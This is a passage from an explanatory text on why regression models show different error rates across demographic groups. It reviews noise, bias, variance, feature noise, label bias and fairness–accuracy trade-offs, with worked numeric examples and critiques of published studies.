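Noise depends on which features the developer has. Chen and colleagues describe it as the effect of variables that nobody measured, so measuring one of them turns part of the noise into something a model can predict. With a given set of features, though, no model can get below the noise. If the best possible prediction for some people is m, any prediction c has an expected squared error of

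noise + (m − c)²

which is smallest when c = m.

If noise differs between groups, even the best possible predictor has an error gap. That predictor has no model bias and no variance, so each group's error equals its noise. The groups' errors can then be equal only if the group with less noise gets worse predictions than the features allow. Chen and colleagues think a developer should consider equalizing errors this way only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure more features.

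Measuring the noise directly would require many people with identical features, and with dozens of features hardly any two people match. Approximations can disagree badly. Chen and colleagues tried several on a yes/no task, predicting from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. A method based on each person's nearest neighbors estimated the lowest achievable error rate at 10 to 19% for men and 4 to 7% for women. Another estimated it at 0.1 to 4% for men and 0.1 to 2.7% for women. Both methods gave a higher upper limit for men, but their ranges for men don't overlap.

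Model bias arises when a model's form can't match the true pattern. Suppose salaries rise by $2,000 with each year of experience for ten years and then level off. A straight line fitted mostly to people in their first ten years will be nearly $10,000 too high for someone with fifteen, and more data of the same kind won't change that. A group with many long-serving employees will have more model bias. An analyst can't calculate model bias without knowing the noise, but two models that use the same features have the same noise, so any difference between their error gaps must come from model bias and variance.

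Variance is the easiest part to estimate. It tends to be high for a group with few training examples or widely varying features, especially if the model is flexible. When groups share a model, however, a group's variance also depends on the other group's data. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) derives the bias and variance of each group's error for models with very many features, and finds that noise in both groups contributes to each group's variance. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) identifies another source of error, which is having to estimate a compromise between the models that would suit each group best. Sharing a model can still be better than fitting separate ones. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, separate models raised the error in both groups because each was trained on fewer people.

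### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how error changes as the training set grows. The developer trains the model on, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples, repeats this with different random samples, and records each group's error on held-out data. Chen and colleagues fit a curve of this form to each group:

group error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples from the group. The first term shrinks toward zero as n grows. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, due to noise and model bias.

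The floor determines how much of a gap more data can remove. In this invented example, β is 0.5 and group A has a floor of 4.

| Training examples per group | Group A | Group B, if its floor is 4 | Group B, if its floor is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

With 100 training examples, the gap is 4 whether the groups have the same floor or group B's is higher. With 10,000, it is 0.4 if the floors are the same and 2.2 if group B's is higher. The curves can also cross, so a gap that vanishes at one training size may reappear at a larger one, with the other group having the higher error.

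Chen and colleagues used learning curves on 13,244 reviews from the book website Goodreads, all of books by its 100 most popular authors. Their model predicted the rating, from 1 to 5 stars, from the words of the review. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The groups were male and female authors, and only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The MSE was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors, a gap of 0.136 ± 0.048. (The rounded errors give 0.134.)

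Both errors fell as the training set grew, but the gap remained at the sizes Chen and colleagues tried. The fitted floors were almost identical, 0.0011 for male authors and 0.0013 for female authors, which suggests that noise contributes little to the gap. Using more words as features lowered the MSE but not the gap, which suggests the same. They then switched to linear regression, kept the number of training reviews for male authors at 1,939, and raised the number for female authors from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for female authors fell far below that for male authors. They concluded that collecting more reviews of books by women might remove the gap completely.

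The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A floor of 0.0011 would mean that, with enough data, a model could predict a review's rating from its words to within about 0.03 stars. People who write nearly the same review can give different ratings, so the true floor is surely higher. Chen and colleagues themselves show, in a simulation with known noise, that extrapolating a learning curve to its floor is unreliable, because at practical sample sizes most of the error comes from the term that shrinks with more data. The sampling experiment is better evidence that the mix of training data matters. But 1,939 is roughly the number of female-author reviews already in the full training set, so the experiment doesn't show what adding more would do.

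Learning curves can also suggest that more data won't help. Chen and colleagues used clinical notes to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in the hospital. Among patients whose notes indicated cancer, error rates ranged from 12 to 30% across ethnic groups, and the curves suggested that adding patients would not reduce them. Chen and colleagues recommended adding features instead, such as laboratory results.

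### Equal errors in the features

Each cause described so far puts one group at a particular disadvantage, such as noisier outcomes or fewer training examples. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, show that feature noise, meaning random error in the features, can cause a gap without any such disadvantage. This can happen even if the noise is equally large for everyone and the training data are unlimited.

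In one example, the outcome equals a single true feature. This feature could be a student's knowledge of a subject, which a test score measures imperfectly. The model receives the true feature plus random error with mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Mean of the true feature | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of the true feature | 0.5 | 1 |

(Khani and Liang write that group B is twice as large as group A, but the slope and intercept they report are correct only if it is half as large.)

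The best straight line follows from the mean and variance of the true feature in the whole population. The mean is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. The variance is 8/3, of which 2/3 is the average variance within the groups and 2 comes from the distance between their means. Of the variance in what the model sees, 8/3 is real and 1 is random error, so the slope is (8/3) ÷ (8/3 + 1) = 8/11. The line passes through the population mean, which gives

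prediction = 6/11 + 8/11 × observed feature

Without random error, the slope would be 1. It is lower because high readings are, on average, partly due to that error, so the line pulls every prediction toward the population mean of 2. The pull affects group B more because its mean is 2 away from the population mean, while group A's is 1 away.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 1 | 4 |
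| Average prediction | 1.27 | 3.45 |
| Mean residual | −0.27 | +0.55 |
| Mean residual, squared | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Variance of the residuals | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| MSE | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The overall MSE is 0.73 and the gap is 0.26. Most of the gap, about 0.22, comes from the mean residuals. Khani and Liang also derive a general formula. With one feature it is

B's MSE − A's MSE = (λβ)² × [B's variance − A's variance + (A's share − B's share) × (difference in means)²]

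where β is the true slope, here 1, and λ is the random error's share of the variance in the observed feature, here 3/11. The example gives (3/11)² × (0.5 + 1/3 × 9) = 0.26.

Group size therefore matters even with unlimited data, because the population mean lies closer to the larger group's mean. If group B were larger, as Khani and Liang write, the errors would be 0.85 for group A and 0.68 for group B, reversing the gap. With groups of equal size, only the difference in variances would matter. A missing feature is equivalent to one with infinite random error, so λ is 1 and the model in this example would predict 2 for everyone.

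### Using group membership as a feature

If the model also takes group membership as an input, it can fit two parallel lines, one for each group. The distance between the group means then no longer affects the slope, so only the average variance within groups counts as real variation. The slope drops to (2/3) ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.4, and the predictions are 0.6 + 0.4 × the observed feature for group A and 2.4 + 0.4 × the observed feature for group B.

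| | Without group membership | With group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's MSE | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Group B's MSE | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Overall MSE | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Difference in MSE | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Ratio of MSEs | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| Mean residuals | −0.27 and +0.55 | 0 and 0 |

Predictions become more accurate for both groups, and the model no longer systematically overestimates one and underestimates the other. The difference in MSE shrinks, but the ratio rises because the error falls proportionally more in group A.

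Chen and colleagues' decomposition separates each group's error into noise, variance and bias, so we can use it to see what has changed. If the true feature and the random error are normally distributed, as in the example, the best possible prediction uses a separate line for each group, with its own slope and intercept. The error that remains, 0.33 in group A and 0.50 in group B, is the noise. With unlimited data there is no variance, so the rest of each group's error is model bias.

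| | Noise | Model bias without group membership | Model bias with group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Group B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Adding group membership removes nearly all the model bias. The remaining gap is almost entirely noise, so neither data from more people nor a better model would close it without making group A's predictions worse. Measuring the feature more accurately would reduce the gap. Averaging two independent readings per person would halve the variance of the random error and lower the best possible errors to 0.25 and 0.33.

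Khani and Liang point out that a model that uses group membership gives different predictions to people with the same true feature. Suppose one person from each group has a true feature of 2.5. On average over the random error, the model predicts 1.6 for the person from group A and 3.4 for the person from group B, although the correct prediction for both is 2.5. Without group membership, the average prediction for both would be 2.36. The model with group membership is right on average for each group because it assumes that an individual resembles the rest of the group, and a well-prepared student from a group with low average scores would have good reason to object to that assumption.

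This difference also persists when the groups change. If group B's mean fell to 1, the same as group A's, the model without group membership would immediately have equal mean residuals for the two groups. The other model would keep adding 1.8 to every prediction for group B until the developer retrained it. Even after retraining, the effect would fade slowly. In the setting that Khani and Liang analyze, about a tenth of it remains after the original data is combined with nine new batches of the same size.

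They tested the theory on three datasets by adding random error to the features of real people and communities. The outcomes are in standard deviations.

| Outcome and groups | Difference in mean outcome | Difference in variance | Larger group's share | Did the MSE gap grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rate in US communities, by race | 1.10 | 0.96 | 50% | Yes |
| Law students' final grade average, by race | 0.87 | 0.01 | 86% | Only without group membership |
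| Law students' final grade average, by sex | 0.005 | 0.04 | 56% | No |
| Secondary school students' final grade, by sex | 0.26 | 0.12 | 59% | No |

The results fit the formula. In the crime data, the groups are equally large but differ a lot in variance. Among law students of different races, the variances hardly differ, but the groups differ greatly in size and average grade. Those differences matter only if the model doesn't know group membership. Without group membership, the gap in mean residuals grew in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose average grades are almost identical. The same pattern appeared even though the real features already contained some error and the true relationships were not exactly linear. The experiments don't show how much of the original gaps came from feature noise.

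### Comparing similar people

In the earlier invented example, 75% of group A's patients and 25% of group B's were younger, and this difference in age mix caused the entire gap. Before attributing a gap to the model, an analyst can check for this kind of cause by giving both groups the same mix of a third variable, such as age.

| MSE | Younger | Older | With the actual age mix | With half of each age |
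|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| Group B | 5 | 18 | 14.75 | 11.5 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 7.75 | 1.5 |

The difference in age mix accounts for most of the gap. The remaining 1.5 needs another explanation.

To look for the cause of a gap, Pfohl and colleagues weight everyone in the test set so that a third variable has the same distribution as in one group, then compare the weighted error with that group's error. When there are many variables, they fit a second model that estimates each person's probability of belonging to the group, and use that probability as the weight.

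Which variable can account for a gap depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues work this out for yes/no outcomes:

| How the groups differ | What to hold fixed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| In their features, but not in the outcomes of people with the same features | Features | The model doesn't use group membership |
| In their outcomes, but not in the features of people with the same outcome | Outcome | The model doesn't use group membership |
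| In any other way | Prediction | The model is the best possible one for each group |

The first two rows also apply to regression, but the third doesn't. For a yes/no outcome, the probability of a yes also determines how unpredictable the outcome is. For a numerical outcome, two groups can have the same average outcome at every predicted value and still differ in how widely their outcomes vary, which leaves a gap in MSE.

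The method's main limitation is that it can't distinguish a poor model from people who are inherently hard to predict. Suppose a model doesn't use an available feature that would halve its error for older people. If its error for older people is equally high in both groups, holding age fixed makes the gap disappear, even though a better model would help group B more. The disappearing gap shows that the model is equally accurate for similar people in both groups, but it may still be less accurate than it could be. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the adjusted comparison alongside the ordinary one.

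A difference in patient mix can also make a model look better for a disadvantaged group. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, examined a classifier that predicts persistent opioid use after surgery. They measured its AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with persistent use above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, although Black patients made up only about 5% of the data.

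Black patients varied more in their risk, and widely spread risks are easier to rank. When Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient with one or two White patients who had similar characteristics, the AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89. The remaining difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, but matching also left far fewer White patients, so the result is weak evidence that the difference is zero. The AUC measures ranking in classification, so these figures don't measure an MSE gap. In regression, a wider spread of outcomes can inflate a group's R² or correlation in the same way, as in the brain-scan study by Fields and colleagues.

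### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Ladhania and colleagues also could not rule out that the records of opioid use were less accurate for some patients than for others. A residual is the difference between the recorded outcome and the prediction, so errors in the recorded outcomes affect any comparison of group errors.

Random errors in the recorded outcomes make a model look less accurate than it is. If the model's true MSE is 10 in both groups, but one group's recorded outcomes contain random errors with a variance of 5, that group's measured MSE is 15. The gap of 5 comes from the records, and improving the model would not remove it.

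Systematic errors are harder to notice because the model learns to reproduce them. The best-known case is the cost-predicting algorithm whose scores Modenesi and colleagues reanalyzed with synthetic records. Hospitals were using it to find patients with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in the original data, which covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

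Black and White patients with similar algorithm scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing mean residuals at the same score would therefore have shown little difference between the groups. But at the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified for the extra-care program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

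Costs understated Black patients' needs. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including barriers to getting care such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate the effect on admissions to the program, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally sick. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic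 conditions was somewhat worse at predicting spending, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on costs.

Finding the bias against Black patients required a second outcome, the number of chronic conditions, which was closer to what the program was meant to address. This count is also imperfect, because doctors can only record conditions in patients they see. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true difference in need would be larger than the recorded one.

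*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a metric for choosing the least biased of several candidate outcomes, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify it in this case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of features affects which patients such a program selects. Some features predict the recorded outcome better than the real one. Past visits to specialists, for example, depend on access to care as well as health. Adding them could lower the MSE for costs in both groups while making the score a worse guide to who is sick.

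## Comparing two models when average error and the gap disagree

Developers usually replace a model because a new one has a lower overall MSE, but the new model may also have a wider gap between groups. Whether any group is worse off depends on how its own error changed, which neither figure alone shows.

### Working out the group errors

Some reports give only the overall MSE and the gap. A reader who also knows the groups' shares can calculate the group errors from them. Write M for the overall MSE, G for the gap, and p for the share of people in the group with the higher error. The higher group error is G above the lower one, so the overall MSE equals the lower error plus pG. Rearranging gives

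lower group error = M − pG

higher group error = M + (1 − p)G

With M = 11, G = 10 and p = 0.1, the group errors are 11 − 1 = 10 and 11 + 9 = 20.

Now suppose a new model lowers M and widens G. The lower group error must fall, because M is smaller and pG is larger. The higher group error rises if

increase in G > (fall in M) ÷ (1 − p)

When the group with the higher error makes up 10% of people, its MSE rises if the gap grows by more than 1.11 times the fall in overall MSE, compared with twice the fall when the groups are equally large. A small group with the higher error is therefore worse off once the gap grows by slightly more than overall MSE falls.

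The group with the higher error under the old model can also have the lower error under the new one. The formulas still hold if the analyst subtracts the errors in the same order both times and lets the gap become negative.

### Four lower averages

The table starts from group errors of 10 and 20 and gives four invented replacements. All four have a lower overall MSE.

| | Error, 90% group | Error, 10% group | Overall MSE | Difference | Ratio |
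|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| New model 1 | 8 | 18 | 9 | 10 | 2.25 |
| New model 2 | 8 | 20 | 9.2 | 12 | 2.5 |
| New model 3 | 8 | 22 | 9.4 | 14 | 2.75 |
| New model 4 | 5 | 12 | 5.7 | 7 | 2.4 |

Model 1 lowers both groups' errors by 2, so the gap stays at 10. Keeping the old model because the new one is "unequal" would help neither group. Chen and colleagues' book-review model followed roughly this pattern when they added more words as features.

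Model 2 lowers the larger group's error and leaves the smaller group's at 20. How much the wider gap matters depends on how people use the predictions. If the model sets drug doses, better doses for one group take nothing away from the other. The gap matters more when people compete for something, such as a limited number of loans. Some members of the smaller group may also be worse off even though its average error is unchanged, since the error could have fallen from 20 to 10 for half the group and risen to 30 for the other half.

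Model 3 harms the smaller group. The gap grows by 4, well above the threshold of 1.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.8. Someone who saw only the overall MSE would report a 15% improvement and miss the 10% rise in error for the smaller group, which is a tenth of the population. The developer could keep the old model for the smaller group and use the new one for everyone else, which would give errors of 20 and 8 respectively, but this isn't always allowed. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, by Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, notes that US lending law is commonly interpreted to forbid separate models for groups defined by race or sex. If the developer can't use separate models, they have to argue that the larger group's gain justifies the smaller group's loss, which is hard to do if the smaller group was already badly served.

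Model 4 is the best for both groups. The difference between their errors falls from 10 to 7, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.4 because the larger group's error falls by half and the smaller group's by only 40%. An analyst who tracks the ratio would report a growing disparity, as in the earlier feature-noise example. Rejecting such a model because of its ratio would be unreasonable, though the ratio shows which group's error fell by the larger proportion.

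### Why the lowest MSE can leave a wide gap

Overall MSE weights each group's error by its share of the data and doesn't include the gap. If one group makes up 90% of the training data, a procedure that minimizes MSE will therefore accept a change that lowers that group's error by 1 and raises the other group's by 8.

This matters most when one model has to serve groups that need different ones. Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a test score. In group A, which is 90% of people, performance rises by 1 point for each extra point on the test. In group B it rises by 3 points. Scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and random variation with a variance of 1 affects everyone's performance. If the model uses a single slope b, the group errors are

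A's MSE = 1 + (b − 1)²

B's MSE = 1 + (b − 3)²

| Slope | Group A | Group B | Overall MSE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.40 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 1.04 | 4.24 | 1.36 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.45 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4.60 | 4 |

The overall MSE is lowest at a slope of 1.2, the average of the best slopes for group A (1) and group B (3), weighted by group size. At that slope, group B's error is four times group A's, even though performance is equally predictable in both groups when each has its own best slope. Raising the slope from 1 to 1.2 lowers both the overall MSE and the gap. Raising it from 1.2 to 2 narrows the gap further but increases the MSE.

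### The fairness–accuracy frontier

A slope of 0.5 would be a poor choice whatever the employer cares about. It gives errors of 1.25 for group A and 7.25 for group B. A slope of 1.5 gives 1.25 and 3.25, which reduces group B's error and the gap without raising group A's error. Fallah and colleagues use a definition that rules out choices like 0.5. One model dominates another if it has no higher error in either group and no wider gap, and is better on at least one of the three. The fairness–accuracy frontier consists of the models that no available model dominates. In the example, it includes every slope from 1 to 3.

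Choosing a model from the frontier requires a judgment about how much each group's error matters. One way to express that judgment is to choose a weight for each group, which doesn't have to match the group's size, and minimize the weighted average of the errors. Weights of 0.9 for group A and 0.1 for group B lead to a slope of 1.2, and equal weights lead to a slope of 2. Moving weight toward group B narrows the gap only until the slope reaches 2. Beyond that, more weight on group B widens the gap again, and group A has the higher error.

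A model can be on the frontier even though another model has lower error for both groups. Suppose the noise in group B has a variance of 6 instead of 1. At a slope of 3, which is ideal for group B, the errors are 5 in group A and 6 in group B. At a slope of 3.25, both errors are higher, at 6.06, but no other slope has a gap of zero, so no other model dominates this one. Fallah and colleagues show that linear models avoid this situation when the difference in noise variance between the groups is no larger than the extra error the less noisy group would have under the other group's best model. Here the difference is 5 and the extra error is 4, so the condition fails. Whoever presents a frontier should therefore mark the part where both groups' errors rise as the gap shrinks, because the only argument for those models is that they make the errors more equal.

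### How the training sample moves error between groups

Developers never know the ideal slope. They estimate it from a sample, and a different sample would give a slightly different answer. Suppose the estimate is 1.2 + e, where e is the estimation error. Substituting this into the formulas gives

A's MSE = 1.04 + 0.4e + e²

B's MSE = 4.24 − 3.6e + e²

overall MSE = 1.36 + e²

gap = 3.2 − 4e

The linear terms in e cancel in the overall MSE because 0.9 × 0.4 equals 0.1 × 3.6. If they didn't, a small change in the slope could lower the overall MSE, and 1.2 wouldn't be the slope that minimizes it. The linear terms remain in each group's MSE and in the gap. If e is 0.1, the overall MSE rises by only 0.01, but the gap falls from 3.2 to 2.8. If e is −0.1, the overall MSE rises by the same 0.01 and the gap grows to 3.6.

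Estimation errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. For illustration, suppose the typical size of e is exactly 1/√n:

| Training examples | Typical e | Rise in overall MSE | Typical shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4, either way |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.2, either way |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.04, either way |

Four times as much data cuts the rise in overall MSE to a quarter, but only halves the shift in the gap. Fallah and colleagues prove this scaling for linear models with two groups and any number of features. The weighted total error rises by order 1/n, while each group's error can rise or fall by order 1/√n. In a simplified setting with large samples, they also prove that a given group has a close to one-half chance of ending up better off than under the ideal model. The two groups can't both gain from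 the same sample, because the weighted total error never falls below its minimum.

Averaged over many samples, estimation also raises error more for some groups than for others. In one simulation, each group had 30 training examples and 15 features, but the features varied more in one group. That group's error rose more on average, because the same mistake in a coefficient changes the prediction more when the feature it multiplies takes larger values. In another simulation, the groups had 50 and 30 examples and equally varied features, and their errors rose by about the same amount. Giving each group the same number of training examples therefore doesn't guarantee that estimation affects them equally.

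These results are theoretical or come from simulated data, so they don't show how large the shifts are in practice. They are still a reason to be cautious about small changes in a gap, because two teams could use the same method on different samples from the same population and get nearly identical overall errors but noticeably different gaps.

### Models with nearly the same overall error

Overall MSE changes little near its minimum, so a developer can also sometimes reduce the gap without raising MSE much. In the example, any slope between about 1.08 and 1.32 gives an overall MSE within 1% of the lowest possible value. Over that range, the gap falls from 3.7 to 2.7. A developer who accepts a 1% increase in MSE can choose among these models and has no reason to default to the one that training produces.

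Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, developed a way to search for such alternatives. The user takes an existing model, decides how much extra loss is tolerable, and finds the smallest and largest disparity among the models within that limit. This reverses the usual approach of setting a fairness limit and minimizing the loss. They argue that their method suits organizations that know how much accuracy they can give up but not how large a disparity is acceptable.

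Coston and colleagues tried their method on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Their alternative models used only a defendant's age and number of prior offenses, and had a training loss at most about 1% higher than that of COMPAS. Among these models, the average predicted risk for Black defendants minus that for white defendants ranged from −0.060 to 0.120. For COMPAS the difference was 0.194, larger than for any of the alternatives. Coston and colleagues connect this to US discrimination law, under which an organization may have to show that a practice with unequal effects is a business necessity. This is hard to show if an equally accurate alternative has a smaller disparity.

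These figures are differences in average predictions, not in errors, so they don't show how much the error gap varies among good models. The same kind of search can use other measures, and Coston and colleagues explain how to adapt it to bounded group loss. Their study also shows a problem with comparing models only on people whose outcomes are known. A bank learns whether someone defaults only if it grants the loan. They used applications to an Australian bank, with simulated funding decisions and defaults, and found that testing only on funded applicants made every method's disparity look smaller than it was among all applicants, and made some methods look more accurate than they were.

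### Is a gap inevitable?

Chi and colleagues conclude from two bounds that a gap "occurs inevitably" when the distribution of outcomes differs between groups. This is a stronger claim than saying that minimizing MSE ignores the gap.

The lower bound concerns the sum of the two group errors:

A's MSE + B's MSE ≥ ½ × (distance between the groups' outcomes − distance between the groups' predictions)²

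If the difference in parentheses is negative, the bound is zero. The distance is the average amount the values in one group would have to move to turn its distribution into the other's. The bound holds because predictions that are closer together than the outcomes must be wrong for at least one group. If salaries average 50 in one group and 60 in the other and are otherwise distributed alike, their distance is 10. If the predictions average 52 and 56 and are also otherwise distributed alike, their distance is 4. The two groups' mean squared errors must then add up to at least ½ × (10 − 4)², or 18. In fact they add up to at least 20, because the mean residuals contribute 2² + 4². When the distance between the predictions is zero, the bound becomes Zhao's result about statistical parity.

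The upper bound limits the gap. Let B be a number that neither the true values nor the predictions exceed in size. Then

gap ≤ 8B² × (difference between the groups' outcome distributions) + 3B × (average difference between the groups' predictions at the same true value)

Here, the difference between the two groups' distributions is the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between the groups, so it lies between 0 and 1.

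Chi and colleagues draw both bounds on a graph with one group's error on each axis. The lower bound is a line sloping down from left to right, and every possible model lies on or above it. The upper bound is a band around the diagonal line of equal errors. Together they enclose a region with two bottom corners, one on each side of the diagonal. Chi and colleagues argue that a model trained to minimize overall error can at best reach one of these corners, where there is a gap between the two groups' errors.

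The flaw is that although every model lies inside the region, not every point inside it corresponds to a model, and the corners may be unattainable. If the upper bound on the gap is 10, the gap can still be 0. Suppose salaries average 50 in one group and 60 in the other, and the features predict them perfectly except for a random error with a variance of 4 in both groups. The best model has an MSE of 4 in each group, so there is no gap even though the average salaries differ. Elsewhere in the paper, Chi and colleagues say only that there is "no guarantee" of equal errors, which is correct.

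The upper bound is also very loose. One of the paper's datasets, Adult, records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women do, a difference of 0.20. With B = 1, the first term alone is 1.6, although a squared error between numbers from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1. Recoding the outcome as −½ and ½ lowers the term to 0.4, still more than five times the gap of about 0.07 measured at an ordinary level of accuracy. The bound does establish that a gap can exist only if the outcomes differ between groups or the model gives different predictions to people with the same outcome. A developer can influence the second condition.

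Chi and colleagues built two training methods on this idea. In both, one part of the model compresses the features into a representation, and another part uses it to make predictions. An opposing network is trained to detect differences between the groups in that representation, taking the true outcomes into account. The model is trained to predict accurately while keeping the differences this network detects small. The two methods use different measures of the distance between the groups.

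They tested these methods on five datasets, with ten random starts each, and compared R² and the error gap:

| Dataset | Outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Earns more than $50,000, yes or no | Gender |
| COMPAS | Reoffends within two years, yes or no | Race |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate | Communities at least 80% white, and others |
| Law School | Undergraduate grade average | Gender |
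| Medical Insurance Cost | Annual medical expenses (simulated data) | Gender |

Chi and colleagues' methods gave the best combinations of R² and gap on every dataset except Law School, where the gap shrank only with a large loss of accuracy. They suspect that feature noise differs between the groups there, but they did not test this. One of the two methods was also unstable and sometimes failed to reduce the gap on three of the datasets.

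The results are less relevant to regression than the number of datasets suggests. Two of the outcomes are yes/no, and the insurance data are simulated. Chi and colleagues deliberately cut the insurance data down to 331 women and 33 men, which leaves about ten men in the test set, too few to estimate their error reliably.

Reporting R² and the gap without the group errors also hides who gained and who lost. Their figures for bounded group loss on the Adult data show why this matters. Tightening the limit reduced the gap from 0.073 to 0.061 and lowered R² from 0.370 to 0.351. Men make up about two-thirds of the data and are much harder to predict, because their incomes vary more around the cutoff. Together with the variance of the outcome, this is enough to estimate the group errors from the formulas for M and G:

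| | Overall MSE | Gap | Men's error | Women's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose limit | 0.118 | 0.073 | 0.141 | 0.069 |
| Tight limit | 0.121 | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.080 |

The men's error hardly changed. The gap narrowed almost entirely because predictions for women got worse, with their error rising by about 16%. These figures are estimates because they use group shares from the whole dataset rather than the test set, but a small error in the shares wouldn't change the conclusion.

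### Forecasts with smaller gaps and larger errors

Published comparisons often report an average and a disparity for each model and leave the reader to combine them. Abrar and colleagues did this for the COVID-19 forecasts whose race and ethnicity results appeared earlier. They also compared rural and small-town counties with large metropolitan ones, adjusting for state, age and health conditions.

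They measured error with the pinball loss rather than the MSE. Each forecast consisted of seven values, such as a median and the limits of a 95% range, and the loss depends on how far the actual number of cases was from each value and on which side. They divided the loss by the county's population and took the square root. A coefficient therefore compares square roots of the loss between counties, and the corresponding difference in the loss itself is roughly twice as large.

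| Type of forecasting model | Average error, compared with compartmental models | Rural error, compared with large metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmental | — | +6.6% |
| Ensemble | +0.7% | +5.3% |
| Deep learning | +3.7% | +4.4% |
| Statistical | +7.6% | +9.7% |
| Simple baseline | +12.1% | +4.9% |

(Compartmental models divide the population into categories such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how people move between them.)

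Abrar and colleagues suggest that deep learning, which has the smallest urban–rural gap in the table, may be the best choice for reducing that disparity. A rural health department would still have done slightly better with forecasts from compartmental models. Deep learning had 3.7% more error on average than those models, and its rural disadvantage was only about 2% smaller in relative terms, so its rural error must have been at least about 1.5% higher.

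Comparing forecasts of different lengths gives a starker example. Rural error was 13.3% higher than metropolitan error for forecasts one week ahead, but only 2.0% higher for forecasts four weeks ahead. Average error rose by about 30% between the two and, by the same reasoning, rural error rose by at least 17%. The gap narrowed because error rose everywhere, but more in metropolitan areas than in rural ones. Calling the four-week forecasts fairer without reporting this would be misleading.

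Both figures were better for models that used data on people's movements. The rural disadvantage was 5.8% instead of 8.8%, and average error was 0.4% lower. But the difference in average error is tiny, and different teams built the models, so other features of their work could explain it. None of these comparisons shows what happens when one team changes one thing about its model.

### When removing a feature helps one group and hurts another

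Developers often remove a feature because they believe it is spurious, meaning that it is correlated with the outcome in the training data but not dependably connected to it. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that doing so can make a model less accurate overall and affect groups unequally. Their theory covers linear regression without noise in which the model has more coefficients than the training data can determine. Many models then fit the training data perfectly, and a standard training procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

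Suppose, for example, that the outcome is the sum of two features, but the second feature is 0 for everyone in the training data. A third, spurious feature equals the first one in the training data. The procedure can put all the weight on the first feature or split it with the spurious one. Splitting it equally gives the smallest sum of squared weights, ½² + ½² = ½ instead of 1² = 1, so the model predicts half the first feature plus half the spurious one. The second feature gets no weight because it doesn't affect any outcome in the training data.

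When the model is deployed, the second feature is 2 for everyone. In group A, the spurious feature now equals the first feature plus the second, so it carries some of the information the model lacks. In group B, it equals the first feature minus the second, which shifts predictions in the wrong direction.

| | Group A, 90% | Group B, 10% | Overall MSE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the spurious feature | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 8 |
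| Without it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Removing the feature closes the gap and lowers group B's error, but it quadruples group A's error and more than doubles the overall MSE. If group B made up 90% of people instead, removing it would lower the overall MSE from 8.2 to 4. Whether the average improves depends on each group's share of the population, so a developer can't judge the removal from the average alone.

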